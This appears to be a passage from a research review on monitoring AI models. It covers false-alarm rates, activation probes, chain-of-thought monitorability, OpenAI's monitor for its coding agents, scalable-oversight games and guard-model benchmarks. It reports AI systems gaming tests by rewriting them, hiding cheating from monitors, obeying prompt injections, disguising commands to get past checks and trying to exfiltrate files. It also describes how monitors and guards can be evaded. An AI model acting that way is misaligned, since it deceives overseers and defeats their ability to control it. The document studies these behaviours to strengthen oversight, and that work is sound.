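Suppose a provider monitors one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 90 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in twelve flagged conversations is harmful. With a false positive rate of 5%, the monitor would still catch 90 harmful conversations but raise about 50,000 false alarms.

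People who review these flags must find a few harmful conversations among many harmless ones. A second automatic check can help. If the first monitor flags 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, a second check that keeps 90% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones leaves staff with 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones. It also misses nine harmful conversations that the first monitor caught. These figures assume that the second check is as accurate on flagged conversations as on others, which is optimistic because harmless conversations that trigger one monitor may well trigger another.

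False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be, so the most useful tests report recall at a fixed false positive rate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, reported this for a probe on Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the latest one. They trained it on agents' work sessions, split into over a million passages. Each passage was a single request, action or explanation that a language model had labelled harmful or harmless.

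They compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that they prompted to score each passage. They set each monitor's thresholds so that it would raise an alarm in about 5%, or about 1%, of harmless sessions:

| Monitor and target false positive rate | Harmful passages caught | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 5% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K3, 5% | 72.7% | 92.6% |
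| Probe, 1% | 65.0% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K3, 1% | 27.7% | 64.9% |

At the 5% setting, the probe and Kimi K3 recognised harmful sessions about equally well, but the probe was much better at locating the harm. At the 1% setting, both missed far more. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the language models that labelled its training data could use several calls on each passage, while Kimi K3 had only one. Language models did better on isolated requests. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful single requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged only 2.9%.

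The false positive rate also depends heavily on what people are doing. The setting that flagged about 5% of harmless sessions in the main test flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At that rate, a million sessions would still produce 5,600 false alarms. Recall depends on where the sessions come from. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of the synthetic harmful sessions that Alfano and colleagues generated, but only 72.7% of those from real deployments.

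To prevent harm, a monitor must also raise its alarm in time. In 66% of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe raised an alarm before or during the first harmful passage. In another 28% it raised one only later, and it missed the remaining 6%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on Beam and found that the probe would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no chance to adjust to the probe, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

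### Why a good score may not make a good alarm

Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can hide poor performance at a strict threshold. If a few harmless cases score higher than every harmful one, a probe can rank most pairs correctly and still catch no harmful cases when the threshold is high enough to exclude those harmless ones.

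In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey a prompt injection. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The test was small and fell just short of the minimum of 40 such cases that Gao had set. Probes were more useful on a set of high-stakes requests, where a classifier that saw only the text caught 38% at the 5% setting, and adding activations raised this to 64%.

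A threshold chosen on one set of cases can also produce a different false alarm rate on another. In the same prompt injection test, Gao set the thresholds of two other monitors to allow 10% false alarms, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20%. False alarms also add up over repeated checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks of a harmless task have about a 40% chance of raising at least one. Operators should therefore measure false alarms per conversation or per task, since that is how users will experience them.

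Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of data. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among m harmless cases. If all m happen to fall among the lowest-scoring 95% of harmless cases, more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed the threshold. The probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% only when m reaches 59. One of Gao's tests had 23 independent harmless cases for this purpose, too few to set any threshold that meets this standard. By the same reasoning, the false positive rate of 0.1% in the earlier example would require 2,995 cases.

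Probes also may not detect anything that a text-only classifier would miss. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 probe variants on 15 open models, using requests reworded in ways that did not appear in the probes' training data. Probes that read activations at the end of the request did no better than text-only classifiers trained on the same examples. Latent Guard, a published probe, did worse than a word-frequency classifier on every model.

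Probes that read activations just before the reply did better. The best caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models themselves refused 32% at the same rate of false alarms. But the probes' scores closely followed each model's own decision to refuse. A jailbreak that makes the model willing to answer also lowers the score, so these probes are least useful when the model fails to refuse, which is when they are most needed. Part of the improvement was also not real, because the probe got credit for catching some requests that the model had refused in unusual words.

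These results are hard to reconcile with those of Alfano and colleagues, whose probe caught most of the attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Training data may explain part of the difference. The original Latent Guard method uses 200 prompts per model, while the Beam probe kept improving up to about a million labelled passages. If so, a good probe needs far more labelled data than one would expect from its simple formula, and a hospital is unlikely to have that much for discharge letters.

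### Who can use a probe?

A probe needs access to the model's activations while the model is running. Getting them is hard because serving software processes many users' requests together and keeps changing how it mixes them. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that works out which activations belong to which request at every step. In vLLM, a common serving program, a probe cannot stop a request instantly, so the model produces at least one more token after the probe flags it. Customers who rent a model over a network cannot install such a library, because only whoever runs the model can do so.

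Probes can also become less accurate when the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and retested them after various updates to the models. Storing the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests and made about 14% of the probes unusable. Probes for personal information were affected most. In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired every affected probe by mapping the updated model's activations back onto the old ones, without new labels.

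Fine-tuning a model to narrow its scope may break a probe that worked on the original. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own discharge letters should retest the probe before relying on it. If the hospital switched to a different model, it would need to train a new probe.

Customers of rented models can still use monitors that read text, which are easier to move between models. *SITO* (2026) tested one such commercial service on messages involving fraud, bullying and similar harms. In English it caught 88.6% of harmful cases and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. In Ukrainian it flagged 4.3% of harmless cases, though the samples were too small to be sure that the two languages differ. It also did worse on conversations than on single messages. Customers should therefore test such a service on their own language and material.

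The provider of a rented model may run its own probes, but it chooses what they detect. The probes described here mainly detect cyberattacks and other misuse, and would not flag a letter that omits the follow-up plan. Control over the model therefore matters more than its size. Yuksel's hospital could attach a probe to the very large model it hosts, while a hospital that rents a much smaller one could not.

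## What does reading a model's written reasoning add?

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, can catch things that the model's answer leaves out. A coding agent might report that its program passes every test when its reasoning shows that it rewrote the tests. This works only if the model writes out its reasoning and the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what determined the answer. Smaller models are more faithful than larger ones on some tests of faithfulness and less faithful on others, largely because the tests measure different things. How developers train a model often seems to affect its faithfulness more than its size does.

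### Why reasoning can reveal what an answer hides

About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations argued for monitoring models' written reasoning in a position paper (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). Their argument starts with training, in which a reasoning model attempts many problems and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. The score usually depends on the answer alone. If a grader marks down answers that admit to cheating, the model learns to leave the admission out of its answer, but nothing directly teaches it to leave it out of its reasoning.

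In tests, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task. Korbak and colleagues also mention an agent that wrote it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. A monitor that saw only the payment might have treated it as ordinary.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how much more models reveal in their reasoning than in their final answers. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. A keyword search is a crude measure, since a model can mention the professor without relying on the professor's opinion. Still, the gap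 is large enough that someone reading only the answers would miss most of the evidence.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that limits how much they can work out without writing. To produce each token, the model passes information through its layers once, from first to last. A later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it as new input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can handle must therefore pass through the text.

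*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) uses a simple puzzle to show a limit on what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model must say where the letters end up after a series of swaps. Starting from ABCD, swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives BACD, and swapping boxes 2 and 3 then gives BCAD. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a guess is right about 4% of the time. When models of up to 14 billion parameters had to answer immediately, they did no better than guessing on puzzles with four or more swaps. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved nearly every puzzle when it could write out each step, even with 24 swaps.

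On puzzles with only two swaps, however, the smallest Qwen3 model solved 9% without writing any steps, and the largest solved 58%. Whether a model needs to write its reasoning therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model, and more capable models will need to write less.

A model may also write out its reasoning from habit when it doesn't need to. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour by reading it, but harmless-looking reasoning is then weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the harmful part in its activations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, therefore treats this monitoring as one layer of defence among several. Monitoring works best against harms that take complex reasoning, such as a long deception, and will miss harms that don't, such as leaving an allergy out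 of a discharge letter.

### How training can spoil the reasoning, or repair it

Even reasoning that a model has to write out may become unreadable. Models learn to write from human text, so they tend to reason in ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more reinforcement learning could make them drift away from it. Developers might also reward models for reasoning that looks harmless, which could teach them to hide their intentions. New designs could also let models reason at length in their activations without writing it out.

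The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", prefer designs that need written reasoning, and publish tests of how well monitors can use it. It does not recommend showing the reasoning to the public, because developers might then feel pressure to tidy it up. Other considerations can override these defaults. For instance, if grading the reasoning made models much safer, that might justify some loss of monitoring.

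Shortening a model's written reasoning to cut costs can also lower its quality. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Another language model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, and its average rating on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

They then tried to reverse the loss by rewarding reasoning that makes the answer predictable. For each request x, the model writes n pieces of reasoning z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an answer. The reward for reasoning zᵢ with answer oᵢ is:

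reward = [log p(oᵢ given x and zᵢ) − log(average of p(oᵢ given x and zₖ) over all n pieces)] ÷ length of oᵢ

Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0, because the reasoning would not help predict the answer. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning and penalises changes in how the model gets from reasoning to answer, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

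This training recovered 56% of the lost quality on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Anwar and colleagues also applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating. Before they applied it, a monitor reading that model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards the monitor caught 37.4%, a big improvement that still left most of the cheating undetected, and its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

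### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that received everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. More severe cases went to a person for review within 30 minutes.

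The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past checks, working around restrictions, trying to send files outside the company and trying to manipulate users. OpenAI attributed this mainly to the agents being too eager to finish the user's task. It had not found sabotage, scheming (covertly pursuing the model's own goals) or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and some others. That is encouraging, but employees probably notice the most obvious cases, so its recall on subtler ones could be much lower. OpenAI was still planning tests with models trained to hide their reasoning. The monitor was also the same general kind of model as the agents, which might make it less likely to report them. Because it read the agents' actions as well as their reasoning, these results don't show how much the reasoning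 added.

### Do smaller models reason more faithfully?

The idea that there might be a best size goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without written reasoning. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not needed the reasoning and might have written it to justify a conclusion already reached. In one family of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model scored as the most faithful.

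That figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the test on other model families and found that faithfulness peaked at about 1 billion parameters in one of them. It also found that weak models often picked the same answer letter whatever the question, which made them look unfaithful. After a correction for this, unfaithfulness rose closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). This is a problem for the test because a model that can answer correctly without reasoning will usually give the same answer with it.

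In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal its final answer before its written reasoning does. They cut the reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, prompted the model to answer immediately, and had a second language model read the text so far and name the answer the first model had settled on, if any. When the probe succeeds much earlier than the second model, the first model is writing as if undecided after its answer is largely fixed.

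This happened often on easy questions. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On general-knowledge questions, the probe's early predictions were much more accurate than the reader's. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved at almost the same rate, so the written reasoning seemed to help the model reach its answer.

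Boppana and colleagues studied the effect of size by comparing the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that its developer had trained to imitate it. The gap between probe and reader was narrower for the smaller models, especially in the first half of their reasoning. This is probably because the same questions were harder for them, so they had to work out more of the answer in writing.

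This is limited support for smaller models. The comparison used only the general-knowledge questions, because the science questions were too hard for the smallest models. Probes did about equally well on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the largest model's gap closed faster as its reasoning went on. The smaller models also started from a different base model, Qwen2.5, so size was not the only difference.

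Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often its written reasoning acknowledged relying on a hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged this. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size accounted for about 7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.07), and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

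However, this result covers a narrower range of sizes than the total parameter counts suggest. The models had 7 to 685 billion parameters, but several were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Young compared models by the number in use, which ran from 3 billion to 37 billion where developers disclosed it. He could easily have missed a difference between a 1-billion-parameter model and a much larger one. OLMo was the only family he tested at two sizes with similar training, and its larger model did better, scoring 81.0% against 56.9%.

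The choice of judge also mattered. Overall faithfulness was 82.6% when judged by a combination of keyword rules and three other language models. Under this combination, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, moving it from seventh place to first. Because changing the judge can alter the ranking this much, a hospital shouldn't choose between two models based on a difference of a few points.

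### Evidence that training matters more

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of removals that change the answer "necessity". They also gave the model each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that are enough to recover the answer "sufficiency". Their overall score is:

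score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When judging whether film reviews were positive, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, for a combined score of 0.883 × (1 − 0.016) = 0.87. GPT-5.4 scored almost 0 on the same task. On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time.

Size did not explain these differences. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B both use 10 billion parameters per token, but necessity on film reviews was 37% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 0% for Qwen3.5-122B. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was the difference that stood out. On mathematics, necessity was 91% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 4% for V3.2, DeepSeek's much larger general-purpose model.

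The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from comparing finished products that differ in many ways, and developers don't always disclose how they trained them. Basu and Chakraborty classed one model, Grok-4, as lacking this training partly because of how it behaved, which makes the argument somewhat circular. Small models also did better than the emphasis on training might suggest. Those with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters averaged 55% necessity on mathematics, well above GPT-5.4's 9%, though only 8% on film reviews.

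In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) had more control because they did the training themselves. They trained copies of 1.5-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models on different data, covering mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or a mixture. A monitor checked the models' written reasoning for influences such as hints. The monitor's score is its recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

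Instruction-following data most consistently made the reasoning easier to monitor. After training on a mixture without this data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a peak score of 0.42 and the 4-billion-parameter model 0.54. Further training on instruction-following raised these to 0.57 and 0.64, so the smaller model with the extra training slightly outscored the larger one without it. Better performance on tasks did not reliably make the reasoning easier to monitor. The experiment is good evidence about training data, but it used only two base models, so it can't show much about the effect of size.

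### Why the results disagree

GPT-OSS-120B appears in three of these studies, with very different results. In Young's test, it was the second most faithful of 12 models, acknowledging 84.9% of the hints that changed its answer. But Basu and Chakraborty found that removing a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer only 0.3% of the time on film reviews and 10.9% on mathematics. Boppana and colleagues found that its text lagged well behind its activations on general-knowledge questions.

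These results are compatible. A model can mention a hint that swayed it, then keep writing after its answer is fixed, in a text where no single sentence has much effect on the answer. A monitor could still use that reasoning to look for signs of manipulation, but a reader could not trust it to show which medical finding led to a diagnosis.

| Study | What the test asks | Finding about size |
|---|---|---|
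| Boppana and colleagues | Does the text reveal the answer as early as the activations do? | Smaller gap in smaller models, on general-knowledge questions |
| Young | Does the reasoning admit relying on a hint? | Almost no relationship |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Does removing a sentence change the answer? | Training predicts the result better than size |
| Xiong and colleagues | Can a monitor detect an influence from the reasoning? | Training data matter; only two sizes tested |
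| Xin | Does the answer follow an altered step? | Larger models follow the step more often |

For the result in the last row, Xin replaced one written arrangement in the box puzzle with another and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step through to the answer 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97% to 100% of the time. Much of this gap arises because small models lose track of the letters even without the change. But when Xin counted only puzzles that a model had got right up to that point, the smallest models still followed the change only about 40% of the time.

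The difference in tasks explains most of the apparent contradiction with *Reasoning Theater*. None of Xin's models could solve the longer puzzles without writing, so the better models were the ones that used their written steps more reliably. On general-knowledge questions, a better model often has the answer before it writes anything. The later stages of training may also matter less when a model has to write to solve the task, since Xin found almost no difference between Qwen3 models before and after those stages from 4 billion parameters upward.

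Harder questions can also raise one measure of faithfulness and lower another. Boppana and colleagues found that the text lagged less behind the activations on hard questions. Xiong and colleagues found that monitors did worse on hard questions, and suggest that a model that cannot work out the answer may rely on a hint without saying so. More questions are hard for a small model, so it could look more faithful on the first test and less faithful on the second.

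A model can depend on its written reasoning as a whole without depending much on any single sentence. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason in writing, yet removing any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. It needed to write something, but other sentences could make up for the missing one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether an error in that reasoning carries through to what follows.

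A low parameter count is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that wants to monitor reasoning. The hospital would do better to test the candidate models on its own letters, using the test closest to what it wants the monitor to catch. If it worries about hidden instructions in referral letters, it could plant some and check whether the reasoning mentions them. The sentence-removal test needs no access to the model's internals, and Basu and Chakraborty estimate that it costs about $1 to $2 per model and task.

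### A small model that writes no reasoning

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a 1-billion-parameter model to turn notes directly into a discharge letter. The model writes no chain of thought, so this kind of monitor has nothing to read. Large models can also answer without showing their reasoning. In Basu and Chakraborty's study, GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of the medical questions with a single letter and no reasoning, so they could not test those answers.

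Asking for an explanation is unlikely to solve this. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but removing one still rarely changed the answer (15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% without the instruction). An explanation that the small model added after finishing the letter would be even less informative, because it could not have affected the letter.

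The hospital may not lose much, though. A model that writes only the letter has no separate text in which to work out a long deception, and its short, fixed task gives it little reason to deceive. Its likely errors are omissions and invented details, which require no planning and might not show up in a chain of thought anyway. The hospital can look for these by checking the letter against the notes, and if it runs the model itself, it can also train a probe. But it does lose a possible explanation for the errors. If the follow-up plan is missing, the doctor can see that from the notes, but not whether the model overlooked the plan or treated it as unimportant.

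## How capable must the overseer be?

How capable an overseer must be depends on what it has to judge. Small specialised monitors do well at recognising familiar kinds of harmful content, but overseers tend to have difficulty judging work they could not have done themselves. For example, a monitor that compares a discharge letter with the patient's notes can be much less capable than the model that wrote the letter, because it only has to find what is missing or unsupported. Judging whether the diagnosis is right takes medical knowledge, and an overseer with less of it than the model may not recognise a plausible mistake.

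That difficulty grows as models improve. If a hospital moves to a more capable model but keeps the same monitor, or the same doctor, the overseer may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained eight models to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks and had monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the models' reasoning. Larger monitors caught more of the cheating, although the largest was not significantly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. But stronger cheating models were harder to catch, which the paper attributes to the better quality of their reasoning.

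### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this problem. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Up to 14 language models played each of four games in both roles. From the results, each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

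chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10¹) = 1/11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that a model below some level of general capability, g₁, cannot really play the game, so its skill stays at a floor, E₁. Above a higher level, g₂, there is nothing more to gain, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. Between the two levels, skill rises in a straight line:

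skill at the game = E₁ + α × (g − g₁)

The slope α is how many points of skill a model gains for each point of general capability g. If α is 0.5, a model that is 400 points more capable in general is 200 points better at the game. The slopes for Guards and Houdinis differed in these games.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Who plays better when more capable | Guard's success at a general gap of 400 |
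|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two answers after hearing a model argue for each | Mainly the Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | Both, but the Guard gains more | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both, but the Houdini gains more | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Mainly the Guard | 9.4% |

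Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The wargame's 9.4% is close to the worked example's 9% only by coincidence. The example uses a gap in skill at the game, while the table uses a gap in general capability and assumes that the overseers use the best number of steps, as explained below.

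The success rates are also extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was 400 points apart. All the models are now old, and they misbehaved because a prompt told them to. Stronger Houdinis did not always do better, so the way a task is set up can evidently matter as much as the gap between the models. In debate and the wargame, stronger Houdinis gained little or nothing, so within the tested range a fixed Guard would have done about as well against them as against weaker ones. In the coding game, more capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no better at escaping notice.

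### Oversight in successive steps

If the capability gap is too wide for one overseer, several might cover it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one. If that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

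Suppose that each player's rating rises by one point for every point of general capability, and that the game favours the Guard by 400 points when the two players are equally capable. If Houdini is 400 points more capable than the Guard, a single step is an even match, and the Guard has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, each Houdini is only 200 points more capable than its Guard, so the Guard is 200 points ahead in the game. The Guard's chance of success at each step is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%, and the chance of success at both steps is 0.76², or 58%.

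| Number of steps | Success with a gap of 400 | Success with a gap of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 27% |

Smaller steps make oversight more likely to succeed at each stage, but they add stages at which it can fail. A wider gap requires bigger steps or more of them, so even the best plan becomes less likely to work. In this example, doubling the gap lowers the best plan's chance of success from 58% to 33%. If the game did not favour the Guard at all, splitting a gap of 400 into two steps would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

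The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that passes one step is fit to oversee the next. If an early overseer wrongly approves a model, every later step depends on that mistaken approval.

### Small and large guard models on a fixed task

Guard models, which are monitors made by fine-tuning, are often small, and some results seem to show that smaller ones are better. *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) tested five of Meta's Llama Guard models and five ordinary Llama models on 100 attack prompts. The 1-billion-parameter guard detected 76% of the attacks, while the current 8-billion-parameter guard detected 33%.

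With 100 prompts, the 76% figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way. An ordinary Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 73%, so the test can't show that guard models do better at that size. A more serious problem is that every prompt was harmful, so a program that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same two guards on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. The small guard caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts and cleared 64.1% of the harmless ones. The large guard caught 21.8% and cleared 97.3%. If every harmless prompt a guard did not clear counts as a false alarm, the sensitivity measure d′, used earlier for human reviewers, is 0.55 for the small guard and 1.15 for the large one. The large guard was therefore better at telling harmful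 prompts from harmless ones, and the small one caught more harmful prompts mainly because it flagged far more prompts overall.

Young nevertheless reports that the small guard was more accurate overall, at 59.9% against 48.4%, on a test in which about two thirds of the prompts were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make the small guard about 64% accurate and the large one about 97%. Google's ShieldGemma guards are better evidence in favor of small guards. The version with 2 billion parameters had a d′ of 1.45 and the one with 9 billion had 1.28, which is close enough to treat as equal.

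*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the strongest comparison so far, tested 33 monitors from 17 developers. For plain harmful requests, it used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones, and ran the test five times. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts. GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model with about 15 times as many parameters, caught 93.5% and took almost four times as long per prompt. The difference in detection was not significant. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the harmless prompts, but with only 300 of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

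A year earlier, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that asking a leading general-purpose model whether a request was harmful worked better than any of the specialised detectors it tested. With newer detectors, that no longer holds for plain requests, but it still largely holds for jailbreaks. When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests in the wording of a jailbreak, the median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the median general-purpose model. The specialised detectors seem to react to the jailbreak wording rather than the request itself.

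Specialised monitors again did better on prompt injection. PIGuard, the best balanced of them, caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. However, Waibl and colleagues had asked the general-purpose models to look for harm, not injected instructions, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

When general-purpose models were used to detect jailbreaks, newer or larger versions within a family mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more attacks. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral flagged 9.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 29.3% for the 3-billion-parameter version, but it also caught slightly fewer attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) compared two sizes of one guard model in its developers' own tests and found that going from 0.8 billion to 4 billion parameters raised recall only from 90.5% to 92.2%. *GLiGuard*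 (2026), also a developer's comparison, found that a 27-billion-parameter guard did substantially worse than several smaller ones.

This evidence supports using a small guard to catch a known list of harmful content, but not to catch unfamiliar attacks. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study, many of them posing as business or research requests. The small Llama guard's accuracy fell less, from 60.9% to 51.0%. But 135 of the new prompts were harmful, so a guard could look robust on them just by flagging a lot of prompts.

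### Recognising a category and judging an answer

The results for guards and for the oversight games are compatible because the tasks differ. A guard can learn to recognise requests for help with a bomb from enough labelled examples, without being able to explain how to build one, and these requests are no harder to recognise when the chatbot is more capable. An overseer that must decide whether a program contains a backdoor has no such examples to match against, so it has to understand the program. A more capable author can write programs that are harder to understand.

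Some work is easier to check than to do, however. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and judge whether answers were right. They measured the benefit of checking as:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers that the checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest for mathematics and logic puzzles. Anyone can confirm that a completed Sudoku follows the rules, even if they could not have completed it. Gains were smaller for questions that depend on factual knowledge, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

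A discharge letter involves both kinds of checking. A modestly capable monitor might be able to confirm that every drug in the letter appears in the notes, since this only requires comparing the two. Deciding whether a drug suits the patient takes medical judgement, and a monitor that would have chosen the wrong drug itself is unlikely to flag the error.

Even a capable monitor can fail if nobody tells it what to look for or gives it the right material. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine language models whether a service had given a customer someone else's personal data. In the easiest cases, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, the models averaged only 58.9%, where guessing scores 50%. Telling them to check that the value was the right kind for the field raised this to 83.8%, and a 20-line program scored 100%. More capable models did not do detectably better, though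 with nine models only a very strong relationship would have shown up.

When the leaked value looked just like a genuine one, no monitor, however capable, could do better than chance from a single answer. The models reached 90.0% when they also had a second run of the request, with other customers' data changed, and a rule for comparing the two results.

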